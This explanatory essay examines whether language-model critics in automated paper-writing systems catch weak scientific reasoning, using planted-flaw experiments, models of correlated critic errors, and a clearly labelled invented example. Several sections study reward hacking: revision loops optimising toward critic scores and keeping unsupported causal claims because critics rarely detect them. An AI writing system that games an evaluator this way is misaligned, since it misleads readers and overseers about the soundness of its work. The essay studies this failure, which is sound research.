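# Can language-model critics detect weak scientific reasoning in well-structured text?

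## How automated writing systems use model critics

An automated scientific writing system uses large language models to turn research material, such as an idea, notes or a log of experimental results, into a finished paper. Some also come up with the hypothesis and run the experiments first. These systems can be fast and fairly cheap. The one described in *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) wrote 166 complete papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 per paper.

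Human editors would struggle to keep up with that pace, so developers also use language models for part of the editing. One model writes a draft, another model (or the same one with different instructions) assesses it, and the assessment guides the revision. A *critic* is the language model, or the agent built on one, that assesses the text and returns a verdict or comments. Some papers call it an "evaluator agent."

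A model critic's usefulness depends on which flaws it detects. A missing figure is easy to spot, but a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results matters more and is probably much harder to spot in a paper that is otherwise tidy and complete.

### Draft, assess, revise

*Self-Refine* (2023) is an early, simple version of the cycle. It used one model to write an initial answer, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The model then repeated the feedback and revision steps until it met a stopping condition, with no extra training. The examples were small, such as making a chat reply more engaging or a piece of code more efficient.

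In a *feedback loop*, a critic's output determines whether and how a draft changes. Systems that write whole papers often use one with an *AI reviewer* as the critic, meaning a critic that writes a peer-review report on a complete paper, usually with scores. In *APRES* (2026), a "Reviewer" model scores the paper against a rubric and comments on it, a "Rewriter" model proposes changes in response, and the revised paper then gets a new score. The rubric is a stand-in for the paper's eventual impact, which nobody can know while the paper is still a draft.

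The loops differ mostly in how they use the score. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps a revision if the overall score rises, or if it ties and the sub-scores show no net drop. If the overall score drops, the system returns to the previous version and stops. *ScientistTwo* (2026) repeats its cycle of review and rebuttal until the AI reviewer gives at least 8 on the ten-point scale of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, or until it reaches its limit on review rounds. ScientistTwo also uses PaperOrchestra in its first drafting step, so one loop may run inside the other.

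When a critic's score decides which edits are kept, a flaw the critic misses has no effect on the outcome, and the system will accept an edit that weakens the science if the critic gives it a higher score. Measuring improvement is also a problem when the same critic guides the revision and grades the result. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses its AI reviewer for both, and checks some of the gains with a second, independent AI reviewer.

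*Paper Pilot* (2026) gives its model reviewers less power. They may comment on whether a section is coherent, complete and properly cited, but they may not approve its scientific validity, the adequacy of its methods or the sufficiency of its evidence. If a reviewer's recommendation conflicts with the judgment of the human who owns the manuscript, the human decides.

In their survey *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) point out that a critic works on the text and its surrounding notes. It can flag a claim that looks unsupported, but it cannot establish from the text alone that the experiment ran as described, and a better model does not remove that limit. They call the typical failure "self-confirming criticism", in which the prose gets more polished but the accuracy of the central claims does not change.

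That settles the question for problems such as fabricated data or a bug in the analysis code, but much less so for bad reasoning, because it often appears in the text itself.

### Structure, soundness and an invented example

A *structural requirement* is a condition on a text's form that one can check without judging its argument. For example, a paper may have to contain certain sections, cite references that resolve, and mention each of its figures in the text. Ordinary software can check most of these requirements.

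A paper is *sound* when its methods support its results, its results support its conclusions, and its conclusions support the findings it claims. This definition follows Dycke and Gurevych (2025), who also model soundness formally in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They treat soundness as independent of how convincing a paper is, so a paper can persuade its readers and still be unsound. Over-claiming, where a paper's stated finding goes further than its results, is a common form of unsoundness.

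A critic that sees only a paper's text has most of what it needs to judge whether the conclusions follow from the results, but judging the method takes outside knowledge of good practice.

The following example passage is invented, including the study and its numbers.

> **5.2 Planning and task success**
>
> We analysed 400 logged runs of a coding agent on the tasks described in Section 4. The agent could choose whether to write a plan before its first edit, and it did so in 160 runs. Runs with a plan succeeded 72% of the time (115 of 160) and runs without one 45% of the time (108 of 240), a difference of 27 percentage points (p < 0.001; Table 2). The gap appears in all three programming languages (Figure 3). Writing a plan therefore raises the agent's success rate by 27 points, and developers who require a plan before every task can expect a gain of this size.

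If Section 4, Table 2 and Figure 3 all exist and contain what the passage describes, the passage is structurally sound. The section has a heading, the cross-references resolve, the text introduces and explains both the table and the figure, and the percentages match the counts. The significance test is also correct.

The last sentence is still wrong, or at least not supported by the study. The agent chose when to plan, and it may have planned mostly on tasks with clear descriptions, which are easier to complete with or without a plan. The results show that planning and success are correlated, but not that planning causes success, let alone that forcing a plan on the other 240 runs would have helped. The breakdown by language doesn't resolve this, because the same confounding could affect all three languages. Fixing the problem requires either a new experiment that assigns plans at random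 or a weaker sentence.

No outside data is necessary to see this. The clue is in the second sentence of the passage.

### Story2Proposal and its contract

Story2Proposal, a writing system from March 2026, is a useful case to follow in detail because it has a critic devoted to reasoning and its developers say where that critic might fail.

Story2Proposal writes a manuscript from an existing "research story", an account of the work to be presented. *Idea2Story* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows one way software can prepare such material. Its pipeline takes an informal idea, matches it to methods from a collection of roughly 13,000 accepted machine-learning papers, and refines the combination under automated review.

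Four agents generate the text. The architect plans the document, the writer drafts it section by section, the refiner edits the drafts as a whole to make the narrative consistent, and the renderer converts the result to LaTeX for typesetting.

All four agents share a "contract", a stored record of the sections, figures and tables that the paper must include and the rules that the finished document must satisfy. The contract gives each figure an identifier and specifies where it must go. When a language model rewrites a long document several times, figures tend to disappear or appear twice because the model treats them as ordinary text. The contract lists the figures outside the text, so the agents can refer to an entry instead of regenerating the figure marker on each pass.

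The critics are a separate set of evaluation agents, each with its own dimension, such as verifying the reasoning, assessing fidelity to the data, or checking visual consistency. Evaluation agent number k reads a piece of text X together with the current contract C(t) and returns a feedback signal r_k, which may describe an issue, state a level of confidence or recommend a correction. The system then pools the signals and updates the contract:

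C(t+1) = Update(C(t), {r_k})

The new contract is the old contract plus any changes required by the critics' feedback. The equation does not include the draft. In the developers' example, the text mentions a figure but never explains it. An evaluation agent detects the omission, and the contract may then require a paragraph describing the figure.

The full procedure, which the developers print as Algorithm 1, runs like this:

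1. The architect reads the story and an initial contract, and produces a blueprint and an updated contract.
2. For each section in the blueprint, the writer produces a draft that follows the current contract.
3. Every evaluation agent assesses that draft, and the system updates the contract with their feedback.
4. The system adds the draft to the pile of finished sections and moves on to the next one.
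5. The refiner turns the pile into a single manuscript. The evaluation agents assess it, and the system updates the contract once more.
6. The renderer produces the final document from the manuscript and the contract.

In the fourth step, the draft that the critics have just assessed joins the pile unchanged, without going back to the writer.

### What happens to a complaint about reasoning

In the best case, the reasoning agent catches the error in the invented passage and returns a clear complaint that the causal claim has no support, because the agent in the passage chose when to plan. That complaint goes into the contract update. The developers mention that an update may add validation rules, change the placement of visual elements, or require more explanation around a particular artifact. The contract might now require a paragraph of discussion next to Table 2, but the passage still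 joins the finished sections with "therefore raises the agent's success rate" unchanged.

Only the refiner has a real chance of repairing the sentence. It receives all the drafts and the updated contract, so it could soften the sentence if the complaint reaches it in usable form. But its stated task is narrative consistency. If the 27-point gain is already in the introduction, the easiest way to make the paper consistent is to leave the gain in both places.

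After the refiner runs, the critics read the manuscript once more and the contract changes for the last time. The renderer then checks the document against the contract and guarantees that its structure is correct. It can enforce a rule that Table 2 must have an explanatory paragraph, but it cannot judge whether the paragraph explains anything or whether a correlation justifies a causal claim. If the critics first raise a reasoning problem in this final reading, no later component can rewrite the argument.

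The running software may do more than the pseudocode shows, since the pseudocode is a summary. The developers write that feedback lets the system correct issues early. This seems right for layout problems, because a rule about figures in the contract shapes every later section, but less so for a faulty inference in a section that is already finished.

The developers also describe an overall objective for the system, R(M) = Σ w_k r_k, where R(M) is the quality of the manuscript M, each r_k is now the feedback from one evaluation agent treated as a reward, and w_k is the weight of that agent's dimension. The system should maximise R(M) while satisfying every constraint in the contract. Structure is therefore required, whereas reasoning only contributes to the sum, so good visual consistency could make up for a poor inference. However, Algorithm 1 never computes R(M) or compares two versions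 of a manuscript. Song and colleagues' system does have a rule that undoes an edit after a bad assessment.

### What the expert scores measure

The developers of Story2Proposal tested it with human experts, which many such projects don't do. Ten reviewers scored manuscripts on eight dimensions: structural integrity, writing clarity, methodological rigour, experimental substance, citation hygiene, reproducibility, formatting stability and visual communication. The single published score for each manuscript combines all eight.

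The developers compared their system with direct prompting, where a model writes the paper in one stage with no contract and no other agents. They ran this comparison with models from four families. They also compared it with a structured writing system they call Fars, on four benchmark papers.

| Comparison | Baseline | Story2Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, GPT | 4.078 | 5.962 |
| Direct prompting, Claude | 3.864 | 6.153 |
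| Direct prompting, Gemini | 3.934 | 6.257 |
| Direct prompting, Qwen | 3.975 | 6.207 |
| Direct prompting, mean | 3.963 | 6.145 |
| Fars, Escrowed Batch Reveal | 4.928 | 5.459 |
| Fars, Symbolic Execution | 5.638 | 5.886 |
| Fars, Hazard-Signature Tombstones | 4.709 | 5.600 |
| Fars, Poisoning LLM-Induced Rules | 5.511 | 5.876 |
| Fars, mean | 5.197 | 5.705 |

The advantage over direct prompting is large and holds for all four model families, so these manuscripts were almost certainly better in some way. The advantage over Fars is about a quarter as large and less uniform than the averages suggest. On the Symbolic Execution paper, four of the ten reviewers gave Fars the higher score.

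The aggregate score does not show whether the reasoning improved. If it is a plain average of the eight dimensions, the whole 0.508-point lead over Fars could come from gains of about 1.4 points each in structural integrity, formatting stability and visual communication, with no change in methodological rigour. The lead over direct prompting is large enough that something else probably improved too, but clearer writing and cleaner citations could account for much of the remainder. The developers say that the improvement over direct prompting was most visible in structural integrity and formatting stability.

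The Story2Proposal evaluation also did not include an ablation, in which one component is removed to measure its contribution. The system differs from direct prompting in having four agents, a contract and a set of critics. Without testing a version that lacks only the critics, we can't tell whether they contributed to the scores, or whether the reasoning critic in particular did. The reported results also don't include how many problems the evaluation agents found or missed.

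Separate scores would have helped. The baseline, Fars, appears to be the system of Tang and colleagues, whose volunteer reviewers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of its papers in March and April 2026. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated presentation higher on average (2.46) than soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00), a difference that a single combined score would not have shown.

PaperOrchestra shows a similar gap, this time in an AI reviewer's scores. Song and colleagues reconstructed idea summaries and experimental logs from published papers and had several systems rewrite the papers from that material. For papers from CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, the reviewer module of the AI Scientist-v2 system scored PaperOrchestra's versions almost as high as the human originals on presentation (3.22 against 3.26) but clearly lower on soundness (2.42 against 2.74). A second AI reviewer, ScholarPeer,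 rated PaperOrchestra's soundness on the same set slightly above that of the originals, at 2.91 against 2.87. Because the two reviewers disagree, it is unclear how far to trust a critic's soundness score, even when the critic reports it separately.

### The failure that the developers concede

Story2Proposal discusses a weakness of relying on evaluation agents to find inconsistencies. If the agents miss a subtle flaw, such as an interpretation that meets the structural requirements but is scientifically weak, the contract may never trigger a correction, and the weak reasoning stays in a structurally valid manuscript. The invented passage about planning would be an example of such a flaw.

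They present this as a possibility and do not estimate how often it happens. Their data cannot show whether it is rare or the normal outcome. They also concede that the system does not generate missing evidence, so an input story with gaps can become a coherent paper with the same gaps.

The developers suggest two remedies for the missed flaws. One is more specialised *critique modules*, components that each handle one kind of check. A module for causal claims, for instance, would check only how the runs in the invented passage came to have a plan. The other is a structured *risk taxonomy*, a fixed list of defined kinds of failure for the critic to look for, which could include "infers cause from correlation". Both ideas are plausible, but the developers tested neither. The work they cite in support of taxonomies, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and Sreedhar, 2025), is from a neighbouring field.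 It sorts unsafe content in chatbot conversations and does not address scientific inference.

Both remedies also aim to improve the critic's ability to notice flaws. Even with a better critic, the procedure as printed would still send the complaint to the contract and add the faulty section to the others unchanged.

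## Why passing structural checks does not show that reasoning is sound

A structural check covers each part of a paper separately, but soundness depends on whether the parts support each other. Dycke and Gurevych model this support as a paper's *research logic*, the chain from method to results to conclusions to findings.

### The research-logic model

In the model, the method is the experimental setup, and the results are what the setup produced. Conclusions interpret the results, and a finding sums up conclusions as a contribution to knowledge. Let F be the set of findings that a paper claims, C(f) the conclusions behind a finding f, and R(c) the results behind a conclusion c. Then:

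- A paper is sound only if every finding in F is sound.
- A finding f is sound if and only if every conclusion in C(f) is sound and the conclusions jointly support f.
- A conclusion c is sound if and only if every result in R(c) is sound and the results jointly support c.
- A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and plausibly produces that result.

C(f) and R(c) contain only what is necessary, so one bad result makes every conclusion and finding that depends on it unsound. Good work elsewhere in the paper can't make up for it, as it could in a weighted sum such as Story2Proposal's R(M). The word "jointly" matters because each conclusion may be true while all of them together are still not enough to support the finding.

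By this strict standard, a paper with nine sound findings and one exaggerated one counts as unsound, though few human reviewers would call it that. The model also covers only empirical papers, and Dycke and Gurevych built it for research in artificial intelligence and language processing. A mathematical proof or an opinion piece would need a different model.

The invented passage about planning breaks the chain in two places:

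| Link | In the passage | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Method to results | Counting successes in 400 logged runs gives 72% with a plan and 45% without | Yes, as far as a reader can tell |
| Results to conclusion | The 27-point difference becomes an effect of planning | No, because the agent chose when to plan |
| Conclusion to finding | Developers who require a plan every time can expect the same gain | No, because the agent might not benefit from plans it would not have chosen to write |

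The middle link fails because the counts in the passage could arise even if planning had no effect. Suppose that every run on a clearly described task succeeds and a quarter of the runs on vague tasks succeed, with or without a plan. If 100 of the 160 planned runs were on clear tasks, the planned runs produce 100 + 15 = 115 successes. If 64 of the 240 unplanned runs were on clear tasks, the unplanned runs produce 64 + 44 = 108. Both totals match the passage.

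A structural check would return the same result whether planning causes the entire gap or none of it, and even if the last sentence claimed only a correlation. Dycke and Gurevych break the reasoning in this way, by rewording a correlation as a cause, in the experiment they built on the model.

### What a critic can check from the text

For the planning passage, it seems right that judging the method takes outside knowledge and judging the later links mostly doesn't. A critic still has to think of task difficulty as a rival explanation, but most readers could do that. In a specialised field, the rival explanation may occur only to an expert, so the boundary between the method and the later links is less clean than in the model.

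Missing information is harder to notice than a bad inference. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested a range of systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, between March and June 2026. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. One deletion removed the disclosures about pre-registration and the statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. The remaining text contains no contradiction, so a critic would have to know that a psychology paper should include such a statement and that its absence leaves room for selective reporting.

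Judging claims about other papers also takes outside knowledge, and how well models do it varies by field. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 45 citation errors in machine-learning papers and 45 in astrophysics papers. Someone familiar with the field could reject 14 of the machine-learning errors without opening the cited paper, but only 4 of the astrophysics errors. Three models working without tools (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) caught 47% of the errors in machine learning and 17% in astrophysics. The mix of errors explains about a quarter of that difference. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the rest to the models knowing the machine-learning literature better.

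Even when the text contains everything necessary, a critic may respond to how persuasive the text is. The research logic covers only a paper's logical appeal, and papers also appeal to credibility and emotion. Soundness and persuasiveness probably go together to some extent, since good evidence is persuasive, but a writer can change one without changing the other. In an experiment in *LLM-REVal* (2025), a language model polished the prose of human-written papers while preserving the reported results, and AI reviewers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

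Correcting the reasoning in the planning passage would make it less impressive, because "planned runs succeeded more often, possibly because the tasks were easier" is a weaker claim than a 27-point gain. A critic that rewards convincing text could therefore score the unsound version higher.

### Repeated critique and shared misses

If a critic overlooks a flaw, the system can run the critic again, but this helps less if the next run tends to miss the same flaws.

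A critic's *detection rate* is the share of errors deliberately planted by researchers that it reports. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) reports a rate of 27% for its review agent, whose main version uses a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. Current critics can reach higher rates. Litvak's best single system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, though these were errors of a different kind.

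When each round catches 27% of flaws, four rounds together catch about 72% (1 − 0.73^4) if their misses are independent. They still catch only 27% if every round misses the same flaws.

Real critics should fall somewhere in between, because some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose a round has a 50% chance of catching each flaw in the easy half and a 4% chance of catching each one in the hard half. The average is still 27%. Four rounds would catch 94% of the easy flaws, 15% of the hard ones, and 54% overall. Most of the flaws caught in the extra rounds would be easy ones. A bad inference in a tidy, complete paper is more likely to be a hard one.

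Litvak's results for a single model look close to the worst case. Running each general-purpose model three times found no further planted errors, although Litvak did not vary the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Adding different systems worked much better, and all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors.

In that figure, an error counts as caught if any system mentions it. Litvak did not measure mistaken complaints, which accumulate in the same way. If each round wrongly flags 10% of sound drafts and the mistakes are independent, four rounds together wrongly flag about 34%.

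Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases between full independence and full overlap. If two critics miss flaws at rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation r, then both miss a given flaw with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 among the detections of six AI reviewer set-ups on the astrophysics papers. If two critics each have an illustrative detection rate of 27%, the formula gives a combined rate of 47% when r = 0, 41% when r = 0.27 and 36% when r = 0.54. The second critic helps in every case, but at r = 0.54 it adds less than half as much as an independent one would.

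Critics from different companies may miss the same flaws because language models tend to make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. This is indirect evidence about critics, because choosing the wrong option in a quiz is not the same as missing a flaw in a paper.

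Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes. A feedback loop in which one model writes and a closely related model assesses the writing has the same problem.

Mixing model families is therefore a sensible precaution, but Gorbett and colleagues found that it achieved little. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered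 more than its family.

Low correlation between pairs of models also doesn't guarantee that any model on a large panel will notice a flaw. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all models fail together, and that this frequency limits any scheme for voting or choosing among them. All the models failed together on about 5% of one set of mathematics problems, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions. Among Litvak's planted errors, every model missed the seven deletions.

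### Averaging the scores

A panel can also average its scores instead of pooling its complaints. Let s² be the variance of one critic's scoring error, and let r now be the correlation between the scoring errors of any two critics. The average of M critics then has an error variance of

s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first stays at r however many critics there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. At that correlation, nine critics reduce the variance to 46% of a single critic's, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 39%. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

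In Kohli's main test, nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a small-scale version of judging whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The test took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, but the annotators often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

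In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) separates lasting biases from random noise and gives the example of a panel of twelve critics whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. The panel reduces the noise to 0.29 of a single critic's, but removes only about as much bias as 1.1 independent critics would. Its scores are therefore much steadier than a single critic's but almost as biased.

The variance formula doesn't capture a bias that all critics share equally, because variance measures only how errors scatter around their mean. If every critic scores every draft two points too high, the average is also two points too high, whatever the number of critics M. This does no harm when a system compares two drafts, since both get the extra points, but it lets more drafts pass a fixed threshold such as ScientistTwo's 8 out of 10. A shared preference is worse, because if all critics give extra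 points for confident causal claims, that can change which draft wins.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores alone do not identify an error that all the judges share. If four critics each give a draft a 7, the draft may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 5 and have a feature that all four overvalue by two points. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an expert's assessment or a deliberately planted flaw.

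### What a pass tells the reader

The chance that a passing draft is sound depends on the detection rate, the share of drafts that were weak to begin with, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of sound texts that the critic wrongly flags.

In a hypothetical example, 300 of 1,000 drafts have weak reasoning, and a critic flags 27% of the weak drafts and 10% of the sound ones. It passes 219 weak drafts and 630 sound ones. About 26% of the 849 drafts that pass are therefore weak, compared with 30% of all drafts before the check.

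The flags are not very reliable either. Of the 151 flagged drafts, 70 (46%) are sound. This is compatible with the false-alarm rate of only 10%, because that rate is the share of all sound drafts that were flagged.

Other illustrative critics give different results for the same 1,000 drafts:

| Critic | Weak drafts flagged | Sound drafts flagged | Weak share of drafts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
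| Structural check that every draft passes | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| One round | 27% | 10% | 26% |
| Four rounds that make the same mistakes | 27% | 10% | 26% |
| Four rounds with independent mistakes | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| A much better critic, one round | 90% | 10% | 5% |

Four independent rounds help considerably, but at the price of flagging a third of the sound drafts.

Passing a structural check is evidence of sound reasoning only if weak drafts fail the check more often than sound ones. This may be true of drafts by human authors, because someone who leaves references broken may also be careless with the argument. But if a system guarantees correct structure for every draft, its weak drafts pass as often as its sound ones, so passing is no evidence of soundness.

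### Revising towards a score

So far the critic has only sorted finished drafts. In a feedback loop, the system also searches for text that the critic rates highly, so the critic's errors matter more.

Even picking the best of several drafts has this effect. Suppose ten drafts are equally good, and a critic's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, independently for each draft. The highest-scoring draft is then overrated by about 1.5 points on average, because it is the one with the largest error in its favor. With nine critics whose errors have Kohli's correlation of 0.39, its average score is still about 1.0 point too high, and adding more critics would lower that only slightly. Chance should matter less when one paper is revised repeatedly, because successive revisions are more alike than separate drafts, but each round can still add more of whatever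 the critics jointly overvalue.

The classic experiments on this problem used reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues optimised language-model output against one reward model while a separate "gold" model stood in for human judgment. The gold score rose at first, but beyond some point further optimisation lowered it.

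Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how that point depends on the reward model's training data. Their theory and experiments give an achievable improvement roughly proportional to

√min(log D, K)

where D is the number of human-style comparisons in the training data and K measures how far optimisation has moved the language model from its starting point. Once K passes about log D, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a decline. Better data raises the limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log D and so increases the achievable gain by only about 40%.

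The formula doesn't carry over directly, because a critic that works from written instructions has no obvious equivalent of D, and a writing loop may not change any model's weights. The rise and fall probably still occurs, because early revisions fix real problems that the critic can detect, and later ones depend more and more on its mistakes.

Economic theory helps explain which improvements a loop will tend to produce. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model by Holmström and Milgrom in which a worker divides limited effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Let wᵢ be the true importance of quality dimension i, aᵢ its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. The agent acts as if a measured dimension had the weight λaᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unmeasured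 one only (1 − λ)wᵢ. It puts effort wherever the next unit produces the largest weighted gain. Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than in the ideal allocation, and generally get less.

The effort needed to improve a dimension matters as well as its weight. Wang and Huang mention formatting as a dimension that takes little effort to improve and factual accuracy as one that takes a lot, so the same effort improves formatting more. Reasoning is at a disadvantage on both counts, because it can be hard to repair and, if a critic misses most flaws in it, a repair usually won't raise the score.

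A system that can only edit text can't run the randomised experiment that the planning passage needs. But it can easily add a clear explanation of Table 2, which would probably raise the score. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, warns that AI reviewers can reward "rubric-shaped writing" of this sort.

The system could also weaken the causal claim, which takes one edit. Whether that improves its score depends on the critic. Suppose, again for illustration, that the critic takes off one point when it detects the unsupported claim, and half a point whenever a paper's contribution looks smaller. With a detection rate of 27%, keeping the false claim lowers the score by 0.27 points on average and correcting it lowers the score by 0.5, so a loop that follows the score will tend to keep the error. Correcting the claim gives a higher average score only when the detection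 rate is above 50%.

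## Experiments that break the reasoning and keep the structure

The cleanest test of whether a critic reacts to bad reasoning is to give it two versions of a paper that differ only in their reasoning. Such pairs rarely occur naturally. Weak papers are often worse written too, so a critic that marks them down may be responding to the prose. Dycke and Gurevych made their own pairs by breaking one link in the research logic of each of a set of published papers. They then compared AI reviewers' reports on the damaged and original versions.

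None of the twelve AI reviewers reacted measurably. Dycke and Gurevych ran these tests between May and July 2025 and published the journal version in 2026. This is the most direct test of the failure that Story2Proposal's developers admit, but how much it proves depends on how the edits and measurements were made.

### Making the damaged papers

The papers came from four large conferences on artificial intelligence and language processing (ACL, EMNLP, NeurIPS and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. All had passed peer review, which Dycke and Gurevych took as a reasonable sign that their original logic was sound.

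A language model, GPT-4o-mini, did most of the work. It first extracted the research logic of each paper in these steps:

1. Summarise the research goal.
2. List the contributions that the paper claims, keep the empirical findings, and rank them by relevance to the goal.
3. Extract the conclusions and link each one to the findings it supports.
4. Extract the results from the text, tables and figures, and link each one to the conclusions that rest on it.
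5. Extract the method, link it to the results, and find the other places where the paper mentions the same items.

The model checked and revised its output once at each step. This produced a map of the paper's research logic, with the passages where each part appears.

GPT-4o-mini then created up to three versions of each paper, each with one type of flaw in the logic behind the top-ranked finding.

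A *finding edit* changes the finding so that it claims more than the conclusions support. If the finding states a correlation, the model rewrites it as a causal claim. If it states a causal claim, the model swaps the cause and effect. If it holds only under certain conditions, the model deletes the conditions. If none of these applies, the model makes no finding edit.

In a *conclusion edit*, the model invents a result that fits the paper's topic but that no experiment in the paper produced, and writes it into the conclusion and the finding.

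In a *result edit*, the model negates or weakens a result but leaves the claim unchanged, so the claim no longer follows from the evidence. For example, it may turn a large performance gain into a marginal one.

Finally, the model edited the paper wherever the change required it. An automated judge then checked the new version. If the judge rejected it, the process started again with the next finding in the ranking.

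Dycke and Gurevych give an example of each type:

| Type of edit | Original claim | Damaged claim |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A speech model, Spoken-LLM, beats text-only baselines and earlier speech models | Spoken-LLM beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | A training method raises accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5% | It raises accuracy by 5%, and an even greater improvement of 7% also occurred |
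| Result | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907 | The score in the results table is 0.807 |

A critic could catch the first flaw by comparing "all existing models" with the list of models in the experiments. To catch the second, it would have to notice that the 7% is missing from the results. It could detect the altered score only if another part of the paper contradicted it, so this task is closer to proofreading than to judging an inference. None of the three flaws is quite like the one in the invented passage about planning, where all the numbers are right but the causal claim is wrong. The edits that turn a correlation into a cause are the most similar.

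### The harmless edits

An AI reviewer may write a different report after any change to a paper, so a difference between two reports doesn't show that the reviewer noticed a flaw. Dycke and Gurevych therefore made four further versions of the papers with edits that should not affect soundness:

- switching sentences between the active and the passive voice
- switching between American and British spelling
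- adding small spelling and grammar mistakes
- adding stray spaces and moving tables and figure captions to the end

They could then test whether reports changed more after damaging edits than after harmless ones.

The final dataset has 391 damaged and 540 harmless versions of 133 papers. The harmless versions average 5.8 edits and differ from the original by about 771 characters, compared with 2.6 edits and 579 characters for the damaged versions. A reviewer that responded only to the amount of altered text would therefore react more to the harmless versions.

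Three postgraduate researchers in language processing checked a sample of 92 damaged versions from ten papers. They judged that 90.2% of the edits compromised the paper's soundness and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal, meaning they changed nothing unrelated to soundness.

The annotators often disagreed about whether an edit harmed the paper. Their agreement was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about edits to conclusions and findings. One kind of edit was ambiguous because it inserted the word "significant", which some readers take as a statistical claim and others as ordinary emphasis.

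The annotators also had an easier task than the AI reviewers, because they saw the edits highlighted next to the extracted logic. Their judgments show that most of the flaws are real, but not how many a human reviewer would find unaided. The experiment included no human reviewers for comparison.

### Twelve reviewers and three measures

Dycke and Gurevych did not check whether a report named the planted flaw. They reasoned that a reviewer weighs many issues and can't mention them all, so one who sees a major lack of novelty might leave out a problem with the method. On average, a good reviewer should still become more critical and write more about soundness.

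They measured this by the number of comments on aspects related to research logic, the share of comments that were positive, and the overall score. For each measure, they subtracted the original paper's value from the edited version's, then compared the average change after damaging edits with the average change after harmless ones.

Nine of the twelve reviewers each paired a general-purpose model with a single prompt, either a generic request for a review or a "guided" version that included the conference's reviewing guidelines. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each ran with both prompts, and GPT-4.1 ran only with the generic one. Two of the other three reviewers, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, were models trained on peer reviews. The third, TreeReviewer, was a system of several cooperating agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini here.

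After correction for the 36 comparisons, no reviewer showed a significant difference between damaging and harmless edits on any measure. Without the correction, two of the 36 p-values are below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about 1.8.

To rank the reviewers anyway, Dycke and Gurevych computed a separation score for each measure and averaged the three:

z = |average change after damaging edits − average change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits

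| Reviewer | Underlying model | z |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ideal reviewer | GPT-4o-mini, with the flaw added | 1.702 |
| Reviewer2 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.126 |
| Generic prompt | GPT-4.1 | 0.078 |
| Generic prompt | Phi-4 | 0.072 |
| Generic prompt | GPT-4o-mini | 0.063 |
| Generic prompt | DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | 0.063 |
| Guided prompt | GPT-4o-mini | 0.053 |
| Guided prompt | DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | 0.051 |
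| Guided prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.044 |
| DeepReviewer | Phi-4 | 0.042 |
| TreeReviewer | GPT-4o-mini | 0.040 |
| Guided prompt | Phi-4 | 0.029 |
| Generic prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.018 |

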